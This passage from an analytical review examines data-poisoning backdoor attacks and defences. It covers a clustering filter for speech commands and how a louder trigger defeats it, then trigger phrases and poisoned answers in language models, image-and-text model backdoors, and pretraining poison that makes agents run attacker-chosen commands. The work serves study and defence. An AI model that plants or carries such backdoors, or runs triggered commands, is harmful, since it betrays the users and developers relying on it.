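The teacher learns only by having its parameters moved slightly towards the student's after each step. The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every recording, so Cho and colleagues adjust the teacher's outputs to prevent that. The student then does best by keeping what a recording's segments have in common and ignoring what differs between them. Cho and colleagues wanted features that describe the speaker, the emotion and other properties that last for a whole recording. In a one-second recording of one word, the features can also retain much of the word.

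Thebaud and colleagues then sorted the recordings into 1,000 clusters with k-means, about 86 recordings per cluster on average. If $C_i$ is the cluster that contains recording $i$, the filter keeps the recording only when its label $y_i$ is the most common one there:

$$y_i = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{y}\; \left|\{j \in C_i : y_j = y\}\right|.$$

Suppose one cluster consists of 86 recordings of "house". The attacker has poisoned a tenth of the unknown words, so about nine of the 86 would be labelled "left" and the other 77 "unknown". The filter deletes those nine. With only 12 clusters, one for each class, many different unknown words would share a cluster with commands, and the most common label would be much less useful for identifying poisoned recordings.

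The last ingredient is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which refines the clusters. Given a set of groups, LDA looks for directions $w$ in the feature space along which the groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside each one. It maximises

$$\frac{w^{\top} S_{\text{between}}\, w}{w^{\top} S_{\text{within}}\, w},$$

where $S_{\text{between}}$ records how the group averages vary and $S_{\text{within}}$ how the members vary around their own average. Features that differ a lot from recording to recording but don't help to separate the groups then count for less.

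### Why the older filters failed here

The filter reduced the baseline attack's success rate from 99.75% to 0.25%, or one test recording in 408. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which use the internal activity of a network trained on the false labels to detect poisoned samples, both left the success rate above 99%.

Class sizes may explain part of this, because about 60% of the recordings labelled "left" are poisoned in the baseline attack. Activation clustering in its simplest form flags the smaller of two groups, which here would be the genuine recordings. Spectral signatures flag examples far from their label's average, but when most of the examples are poisoned, that average lies closer to the poisoned recordings. The new filter avoids this problem because it compares labels within a cluster of similar sounds, where the poisoned recordings are still a minority.

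But class size can't be the whole explanation. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders*, Mehlman, Shi and colleagues ran nearly the same attack on a version of the data with at most about 3,000 recordings per class. The poison made up only about a tenth of the target class, yet both older methods still missed much of it or flagged many clean recordings.

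### Twelve conditions

Thebaud and colleagues repeated the attack with different source and target classes and different trigger sounds, volumes and positions. They tested one version of the filter that deletes suspicious recordings from every class and another that deletes them from a single class. Unless the table lists other settings, the source is the unknown words, the target is "left", and the trigger is a clap at 10% volume at the start of the recording.

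| Condition | Success without filter | Success, all classes filtered | Success, one class filtered | Poison removed | Accuracy without filter, with all classes filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.75% | 0.25% | 5.15% | 99.72% | 86.91%, 91.37% |
| Target "on" | 99.51% | 7.60% | 36.03% | 99.80% | 87.55%, 92.49% |
| Source "no" | 99.51% | 0.25% | 97.53% | 99.68% | 87.53%, 93.60% |
| Source "no", target "on" | 100% | 0% | 0.25% | 100% | 86.83%, 92.84% |
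| Clap at 50% volume | 100% | 99.51% | 100% | 0.02% | 86.85%, 82.86% |
| Clap at 2% volume | 100% | 0.49% | 0% | 99.82% | 86.48%, 93.21% |
| Clap at a random position | 97.30% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 99.85% | 86.56%, 93.17% |
| Music throughout | 98.28% | 20.83% | 31.62% | 98.61% | 86.64%, 90.70% |
| Whistle | 99.02% | 1.23% | 1.47% | 99.82% | 86.52%, 92.49% |
| Bark | 99.75% | 22.06% | 25.25% | 97.56% | 85.21%, 88.83% |
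| Targets "left" and "on" | 99.63% | 0.37% | 0.12% | 99.70% | 87.23%, 98.28% |
| No poison | 0% | – | – | – | 94.56%, 93.76% |

Without the filter, none of these choices mattered much. The attack worked at least 97.3% of the time, even with the clap at a fifth of its baseline volume or at random positions. In the clean-label attack by Li Xinyuan and colleagues, a quiet horn mostly failed, so the dirty-label attack probably works so well with a quiet trigger because of its false labels. Using 5,400 poisoned recordings may also have helped, by repeating even a poor trigger often enough for the model to learn it. A smaller attack might have revealed larger differences between the sounds.

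The condition with two targets is hard to interpret. If the same clap on the same source class had two different labels, nothing in the input would determine which command the model should output, and neither target could reach 99%. The attack must have used distinguishable triggers, or the success rate must have counted either command as a success.

### A few dozen survivors are enough

The filter removed more than 97% of the poisoned recordings in every condition except the loud clap, but the attack's success rate afterwards ranged from zero to 22%. A high removal rate can be misleading when the attack starts with 5,400 poisoned recordings. Removing 98.61% of the recordings with music still leaves about 75, and removing 97.56% of those with a bark leaves about 130. In a separate test, Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise the success rate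 sharply.

They state that the filter deals effectively with claps, whistles, barks and music. This is true of the share of poisoned samples it removes, but playing the bark to the finished model still produces the wrong command more than one time in five.

It isn't clear why music and barks survive more often. Music lasts for the whole recording and the clap for only part of it, so music has more opportunity to alter the features. The bark doesn't have this advantage, but it may have been louder than the clap before the attacker turned both down to 10%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the type of sound from the effect of its loudness.

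### Why did the loud clap get through?

Raising the clap from 10% to 50% of its original volume makes it about 14 decibels louder. At the higher volume, the filter removed 0.02% of the poison, about one recording out of 5,400, and the attack still worked 99.51% of the time. The filter also deleted 5.83% of the clean recordings, which may be why accuracy fell below that of the unfiltered model.

These figures suggest that the loud clap probably became the most important feature of the poisoned recordings. A recording of "house" with a quiet clap lies near other recordings of "house", most of which are labeled "unknown". If the clap is loud, the recording may instead lie near others with a loud clap, all of which are labeled "left". The poison would then form its own clusters, where "left" is the most common label, and the filter would keep every recording in them. There was enough poison to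 fill about 63 clusters of average size.

The filter kept all but one of the poisoned recordings, which suggests that they were clustered together. If the louder clap had scattered them among clusters of ordinary words, "left" would still have been a minority label in most of those clusters, and the filter would have caught many of the poisoned recordings.

Experiments on images provide related evidence that a network can learn a trigger without labels. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, found that triggers which survive the random changes made during label-free training can put images in the wrong clusters. DINO also rewards a network for keeping whatever survives such changes, and a loud clap is harder to mask with background noise than a quiet one. However, a clap at the start will be missing from segments cut from later in the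 recording, so the comparison with the image experiments is imperfect.

The loud clap is also the trigger a person would notice most easily, so an owner who uses this filter could make up for its main weakness by listening to a few recordings from each class.

### Why filtering one class can fail

Filtering every class deletes about 5% to 8% of the clean recordings. Even on data with no poison, the filter deleted 5.45%, or about 4,660 recordings, presumably because some recordings of one word sound like another word. If the attacker chose only one target, most of these deletions are unnecessary. Filtering a single class reduced the loss of clean recordings in the baseline attack from 5.50% to 0.26%.

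But the filter then has to pick the right class. When the source was "no" and the target was "left", the attack still worked 97.53% of the time. The number of clean recordings deleted suggests that the filter cleaned a class the attacker hadn't touched:

| Condition | Clean recordings deleted when filtering one class |
|---|---|
| The eight single-target attacks in which success fell to 36% or less | 0.25% to 0.46% |
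| Source "no", target "left" | 1.47% |
| Clap at 50% volume | 1.45% |
| No poison | 1.39% |

The unpoisoned data had no correct class to find, and with the loud clap the target class contained almost nothing suspicious. The attack from "no" to "left" resembles these two cases far more than it resembles the successful ones.

The small source class probably caused the mistake. A tenth of the unknown words is about 5,400 recordings, whereas a tenth of the "no" recordings is about 300. The filter deleted about 1,190 unpoisoned recordings from a single class, or 1.39% of the unpoisoned data, so ordinary errors in one clean class can outnumber the poison in the attacked one by about four to one. Armory counts both attacks as 10% poison, which hides this difference.

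A small source class doesn't always make filtering fail. The attack from "no" to "on" had about as few poisoned recordings, and filtering one class reduced its success to 0.25%. The choice of class may have been close in both cases. An owner who doesn't know the source class can't tell which result to expect, so filtering all the classes is safer, although it removes more clean data.

### Do the accuracy figures add up?

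The unfiltered model's accuracy fell from 94.56% without poison to about 87% in every attack. As with the baseline, most of that drop comes from the test set, where every source-class recording carries the trigger. If the attack always works, the model can be right only on the other eleven twelfths:

$$94.56\% \times \tfrac{11}{12} = 86.7\%.$$

The reported accuracies range from 85.21% to 87.55%, so the poisoned models may have been almost as accurate on clean speech as the unpoisoned one. According to Armory's *Poisoning*, the testbed's guide to these attacks, accuracy on the partly triggered test set should stay high in a well-executed attack. But if the 12 classes are the same size and the attack always works, that accuracy can't exceed 91.7%.

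The same effect exaggerates the filter's benefit. In the baseline attack, filtering all classes raised accuracy from 86.91% to 91.37%, mainly because the model stopped classifying unknown words with a clap as "left". On unpoisoned data, the filter lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is a better estimate of its effect on ordinary users.

Some of the accuracies for filtering one class can't come from the same kind of test. If the attack succeeds on a share $a$ of the source class, accuracy on the partly triggered test set can be at most

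$$1 - \frac{a}{12}.$$

With the loud clap, the attack worked every time after filtering one class, so accuracy could be at most 91.7%, but the reported figure is 95.77%. Reported accuracy also exceeds the limit for the attack from "no" to "left" (93.60% against a limit of 91.9%) and for the target "on" (97.55% against a limit of 97.0%). Either Thebaud and colleagues measured these accuracies on clean recordings or some of the figures are wrong.

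They report that filtering one class instead of all of them improves accuracy by 3.40% on average. That average is unreliable if the two columns come from different tests. The largest gain in the average, 12.9 points, was with the loud clap, where both versions of the filter failed. On the unpoisoned data, where adding a trigger can't cause this problem, the gain was 0.76 points.

The 98.28% accuracy for the attack with two targets is also doubtful. It is nearly four points higher than the unpoisoned model's accuracy, and no other result suggests that deleting data made the model that much better.

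### Does the choice of class affect the defence?

Thebaud and colleagues conclude that the choice of source or target class doesn't affect their defence. The removal rates support this, since the filter removed between 99.68% and 100% of the poison for all four pairs of classes. But after filtering, the attack on unknown words succeeded 7.60% of the time when the target was "on", compared with 0.25% when it was "left". More poison got through the filter in the "left" attack, about 15 recordings against 11, so the difference must have arisen when the model trained on the remaining data.

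The gap of 7.35 percentage points between single runs could be chance. In a separate test, the experiment was run ten times, each time with a different set of 54 poisoned recordings left in the data, and the standard deviation of the success rate was 5.8 points. If the two attacks vary by about as much, a gap of this size is unremarkable.

Filtering one class gives a larger gap, 36.03% for "on" against 5.15% for "left", which is harder to put down to chance. But if the filter picked the right class, the same 11 or so poisoned recordings should have survived in both versions, yet the attack on "on" worked 7.60% of the time in one and 36.03% in the other. The additional clean recordings may have made a difference, or the results may vary much more than the ten repeated runs suggest. We can't tell whether "on" is an easier target until someone repeats each condition several times.

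Mehlman and colleagues tested the choice of class much more widely, with another defence that learns its features without labels. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recording into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They split the recordings under each label into two groups and fit a bell-shaped distribution to each. If one group's distribution predicts the other group badly, the label probably contains two kinds of recording, and the class is suspect. In their main test, the target class scored almost twice as high as the others, and removing the smaller set of false recordings reduced attack success from 100% to 5%.

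They then tried every pair of source and target among 11 speech classes, once with a clap and once with a whistle, for a total of 220 attacks. The method separated poisoned from clean recordings almost perfectly in about 72% of the attacks with a clap and 62% of those with a whistle. When it failed to identify the target class, it was mostly in attacks with a clap where the target was the "other" class, which, like the unknown class, is a mixture of words. Those recordings already differ so much from each other that a further group doesn't stand out.

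So the choice of class clearly matters for that defence. It might matter less for the DINO filter, which compares labels within small clusters and doesn't need a class to be uniform. But Thebaud and colleagues used the unknown words only as a source. They tested four of the 132 possible source-target pairs, plus the attack with two targets.

### What remains untested

All these attacks poisoned 10% of one source class. Mehlman and colleagues varied that share from 1% to 30%, and their method failed to identify the target class only at 1%, or about 30 recordings. The experiments with the DINO filter suggest that a few dozen poisoned recordings can make an attack work, so an attack too small for a defence to detect could still succeed. The DINO filter might do better against small attacks, because a few poisoned recordings are unlikely to form a majority in any cluster, but none of the twelve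 conditions had only 30 poisoned recordings.

Speech Commands is also an unusually convenient dataset for this defence. Each recording lasts one second and contains one word, so similar recordings should usually have the same label. In a task such as recognising a speaker's emotion, two people can say the same sentence and need different labels. If the clusters grouped recordings by their words, the filter would then delete many correctly labelled examples. Longer recordings would also be harder to filter if they contained several words and only one determined the label. The attacks also mixed the trigger into the recording digitally, so the results don't show how well either the backdoor or the filter would work with a real clap in an echoing room.

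Another defence from the same research group has different strengths. In *Joint Energy-Based Model for Robust Speech Classification System against Dirty-Label Backdoor Poisoning*, Šůstek, Joshi and colleagues (2023) leave the poisoned data in place and train the model on random 610-millisecond windows from each one-second recording. To classify a new recording, the model combines its predictions for 40 windows. A clap in the first tenth of a second is missing from every window that starts after it, so most of the windows may contain only speech. The method works especially well against short or hard-to-hear triggers, but it slightly reduces accuracy. It should have more difficulty with music that lasts throughout the recording, because every window would contain some of it. An ordinary classifier trained on the same windows also became more resistant, though less so, without losing accuracy.

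Other researchers have since looked for the trigger while the trained model is in use. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes an online defence that tries to detect triggered recordings as they arrive and remove the trigger's effect. It also notes that few backdoor defences are yet designed for speech recognition.

The attacker did not know about the filter in any of the twelve conditions. Thebaud and colleagues varied the attack in ordinary ways, and one of those variations, a louder clap, completely defeated the filter. The low success rates in the other rows were therefore obtained with triggers that the filter happened to handle, and they don't set an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve by choosing the trigger with the filter in mind.

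## Does the same attack work on language models?

The same attack works on language models as long as the training data pair each input with a correct output. A language model can learn to respond to a phrase in a text much as an image classifier responds to a sticker on a dog. The attacker still changes labels if the model is a text classifier, since it picks from a fixed list of classes. A chatbot writes an answer, so the attacker changes the answer in the training data, and the target class becomes a kind of output, such as a refusal or a particular wrong word.

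### A phrase in place of a sticker

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a review that calls a 3D film exhilarating. The attacker inserts the name "James Bond" and labels the review "negative".

An attacker can make a text trigger less noticeable by choosing a neutral phrase, but can't make the words fainter, as with a blended image. The wrong label may still reveal the attack. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) describe a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech", which an inspector would probably question.

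Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained three language models, each with two or three billion parameters, on ten text tasks with about 500 examples each. For each trigger, they added 150 dirty-label examples, a poisoning rate of 3%. They then tested the models on classification tasks that were not in the training data:

| Name inserted in the test text | LLaMA 3.2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
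| James Bond (trigger) | 89.5% | 98.6% | 89.1% |
| Martin King (trigger) | 90.1% | 95.9% | 90.9% |
| Paris France (trigger) | 91.7% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Tom Jerry (never a trigger) | 19.9% | 20.1% | 18.8% |

The models gave the target label about 20% of the time even with a name that was never a trigger, so the backdoors account for roughly 70 to 78 percentage points of the success rates. Training one model on all three triggers changed each rate by less than two points.

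The models had learned the trigger phrase, not just its individual words. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 86.8% of the time with the full name "James Bond", but 42.7% with "James" alone and 40.8% with "Bond" alone. Reversing the two words also weakened the attack. A defender who tests suspicious words one at a time could therefore underestimate a backdoor or miss it.

### A wrong answer in place of a wrong label

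Developers turn a general language model into an assistant partly through *instruction tuning*, training it on requests paired with suitable answers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned such data in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. One of their examples is a question about how often a Chopin society in Warsaw holds a competition, with accompanying text that mentions James Bond. The attacker replaces the correct answer, "five years", with "James Bond".

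In their main dirty-label experiments, they added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to five training tasks and tested the models on 13 other tasks. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of the triggered texts. The backdoor spread to tasks the attacker never poisoned because instruction tuning teaches a model to apply what it learns from one task to another. Larger models were also easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as the 770-million-parameter model.

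Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) compared poisoned training examples that had wrong labels with ones that had correct labels in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They trained FLAN-T5, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the clean-label attack, they added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive reviews, 5% of that class, and left their labels unchanged. The model then classified 99.2% of negative test reviews as positive when they ended with the phrase, compared with 9.9% for a model trained without poison.

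For dirty-label attacks, they added the phrase to negative reviews and changed the answer to "positive". They poisoned only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative class, or roughly 7 to 18 reviews if the two classes were about the same size. The clean-label attack used 181, about 10 to 25 times as many, and they note that clean-label attacks generally need higher poisoning rates. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives a roughly tenfold difference, with dirty-label attacks reaching 90% success at a poisoning rate of 0.145% and clean-label attacks at 1.5%. False labels therefore give an advantage on text as well as on images and speech, although its size varies with the task and the trigger.

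Poisoning with correct answers worked better here than poisoning with correct labels did in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where even 1,250 patched images usually failed to plant a backdoor. Short reviews may be harder to classify than photographs, which would make the added phrase more useful to the model, but Raghuram and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The position of the phrase also mattered. When the phrase was at the end of the training reviews, the attack worked 99.2% of the time if the test review also had it at the end, but only 35.2% of the time if the test review had it at a random position.

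When answers are open-ended, it can be hard to tell whether an example is dirty-label. If an attacker adds an advertisement to an otherwise correct answer, most of the answer still fits the question. In the instruction-tuning experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Those answers matched the requests and were wrong only because the developer wanted a refusal, whereas a dog labelled "cat" is wrong whatever the developer wants. A check that compares each answer with its question could therefore miss such answers.

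The kind of attack also depends on which part of the data the attacker can write. Raghuram and colleagues note that some paid workers may write only the requests, which restricts them to clean-label attacks, while others may write only the answers. Those who write only answers resemble the image annotators who control labels but not photographs.

### When the model reads images as well

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. An attacker could add a coloured square to a photograph of a cat, keep the question "What animal is this?" and change the answer to "a dog". The trigger could also be an unusual word in the question, or the word and the square together.

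*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compared these choices on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The table gives attack success for LLaVA first and Qwen second:

| Trigger | Makes the model refuse | Adds a chosen sentence to the answer | Replaces one concept with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 100%, 99.9% | 100%, 100% | 73.0%, 77.5% |
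| Small patch on the image | 0%, 5.2% | 0%, 0% | 17.1%, 19.9% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 97.3%, 64.3% | 93.5%, 29.9% | 70.2%, 36.3% |
| Text and patch together | 100%, 100% | 99.2%, 99.9% | 77.5%, 38.8% |

Text triggers almost always produced the intended refusals and added sentences, while the patch almost never did. In the concept-replacement attack on LLaVA, the model gave the substitute 17.1% of the time with the patch and 11.2% without it, so the patch added only 5.9 percentage points.

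When the poisoned examples contained both the text trigger and the patch, the models mostly learned to respond to the text. For refusals in LLaVA, the text alone worked 100% of the time and the patch alone never did. An attacker who wants a backdoor that requires both triggers may therefore get one that requires only the text.

Small patches can still work when more of the training data is poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate, the patch made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time, even though the part of the model that processes images stayed fixed during training. The failures at 1% therefore don't show that models trained this way are safe from visual triggers.

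### Finding a backdoor in an image-and-text model

Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that makes a classifier assign images to one class, but a vision-language model writes sentences instead of choosing a class. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for a word that the model produces too readily when it can't see the image well. The poisoned training data repeats the target word so often that the model may favour it even without the trigger, although a clear photograph normally hides this preference.

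They add heavy noise to an ordinary photograph and compare the model's word scores for the noisy and original versions. If $\ell(w \mid V)$ is the score for word $w$ given the original image and $\ell(w \mid V')$ is the score given the noisy one, the adjusted score is

$$(1+\lambda)\,\ell(w \mid V') - \lambda\,\ell(w \mid V).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to words that become more likely as the image becomes less clear. The method collects the words produced this way for 100 photographs and removes those that also appear in a more reliable description of the same photograph. If "dog" makes up 6% of the remaining words and the next most common word makes up 2%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The method treats a gap above 2.3 points as a sign of a backdoor.

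Guo and colleagues tested six attacks on three models, with 24 poisoned and 24 clean versions for each combination of attack and model. Their detection accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse scored about 90% on an ordinary patch attack, but 50% to 56% on one that changed the image's colours. Random guessing would score 50%.

HalluProbe identifies backdoored models, not poisoned examples, so an owner can't use it to find what to delete. It also needs access to the model's internal word scores, which a company that only rents the model may not have. All the attacks in the main tests changed the answers, and the method assumes that the attacker wants a particular word. A backdoor that produces many different harmful answers might not leave one word to find.

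Another limitation is that the method wrongly flagged one or two of the 24 clean models in every combination. If 5% of models had backdoors, and the method caught 95% of those but also flagged 8% of clean models, fewer than four in ten flagged models would have a backdoor.

### Does reasoning protect the model?

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, by Corallo and colleagues, tests image networks connected to a fixed logic program, though its title could suggest language models that reason step by step. In one task, the network reads a handwritten digit and the program adds it to a second number. The attacker can put a trigger on the image but can't change the second number or the rules of addition.

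With a patch as the trigger, an ordinary network gave the attacker's chosen sum at least 99.8% of the time, but success fell to about 8% to 10% with the logic program. If the trigger makes the network read a digit as 4, the program returns 9 only when the second number is 5, which happens about one time in ten.

The protection depends on the target. In multiplication, misreading the digit as 0 always gives a product of 0, and that attack still worked 99.9% of the time. A product of 13 is impossible with two single digits, and that attack never worked. Corallo and colleagues measure this limit with a target's *reachability*,

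$$R(t) = \max_z \Pr_c\left[K(z,c)=t\right],$$

where $z$ is what the network reads in the image, $c$ is the second number and $K$ is the program's answer. Reachability is the highest success rate the attacker can get by causing the same misreading every time. It is about 0.1 for the sum 9, 1 for the product 0 and 0 for the product 13.

Language models that write out their reasoning don't have this protection, because no fixed program stops the model from writing a false step or an answer that doesn't follow from its steps. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) finds that step-by-step reasoning gives attackers more ways to hide poison but makes the attacks harder to carry out. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, the reasoning in the poisoned examples helped the backdoor work in unfamiliar settings, so written reasoning is not a dependable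 defence.

### Pretraining text has no labels

Before instruction tuning, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This *pretraining* teaches it to predict each *token*, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

When a language model is trained to predict text, the correct answer at each step is the next token. Whoever writes the document supplies both the input and the answer, so there is no separate label to falsify. There are also no source or target classes. Poisoning this text can plant a backdoor, but that is a related attack, not a dirty-label one. A defender can't look for examples that contradict their labels and has to judge whether the document itself is suspicious.

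*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents of this kind were enough to make models of every size tested write gibberish when they saw a trigger. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, while the largest model trained on 260 billion. In separate tests, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

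Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and an easy one to notice. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, tested a more dangerous one. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker:

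| Model size (parameters) | Success with an ordinary piece of text as the trigger | Success with a rare string as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are much higher than the chance of success in a single attempt. For each test request, Hu and colleagues drew 32 samples from the model and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If each sample contains it with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is

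$$1-(1-q)^{32}.$$

A $q$ of about 8% is enough to reach 92.7%. The average rate per sample must be at least that high, but it could be much higher if some requests trigger the backdoor far more reliably than others. Hu and colleagues argue that counting any success is appropriate because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Clean training after pretraining didn't remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of that training and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoor either. On general benchmarks, poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and unpoisoned models averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

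The attack was much weaker with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of test requests, even with 32 samples per request. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish study, so the amount of text needed to plant one backdoor may be far too little for another. The trigger, the behaviour and the later training all differed, so it's unclear from this comparison which of them made the second backdoor harder to plant.

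Success rose with model size across the three models, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they haven't tested this. They recommend checking an agent's commands before it runs them, because a defender can't remove an ordinary trigger from users' requests without making the agent less useful.
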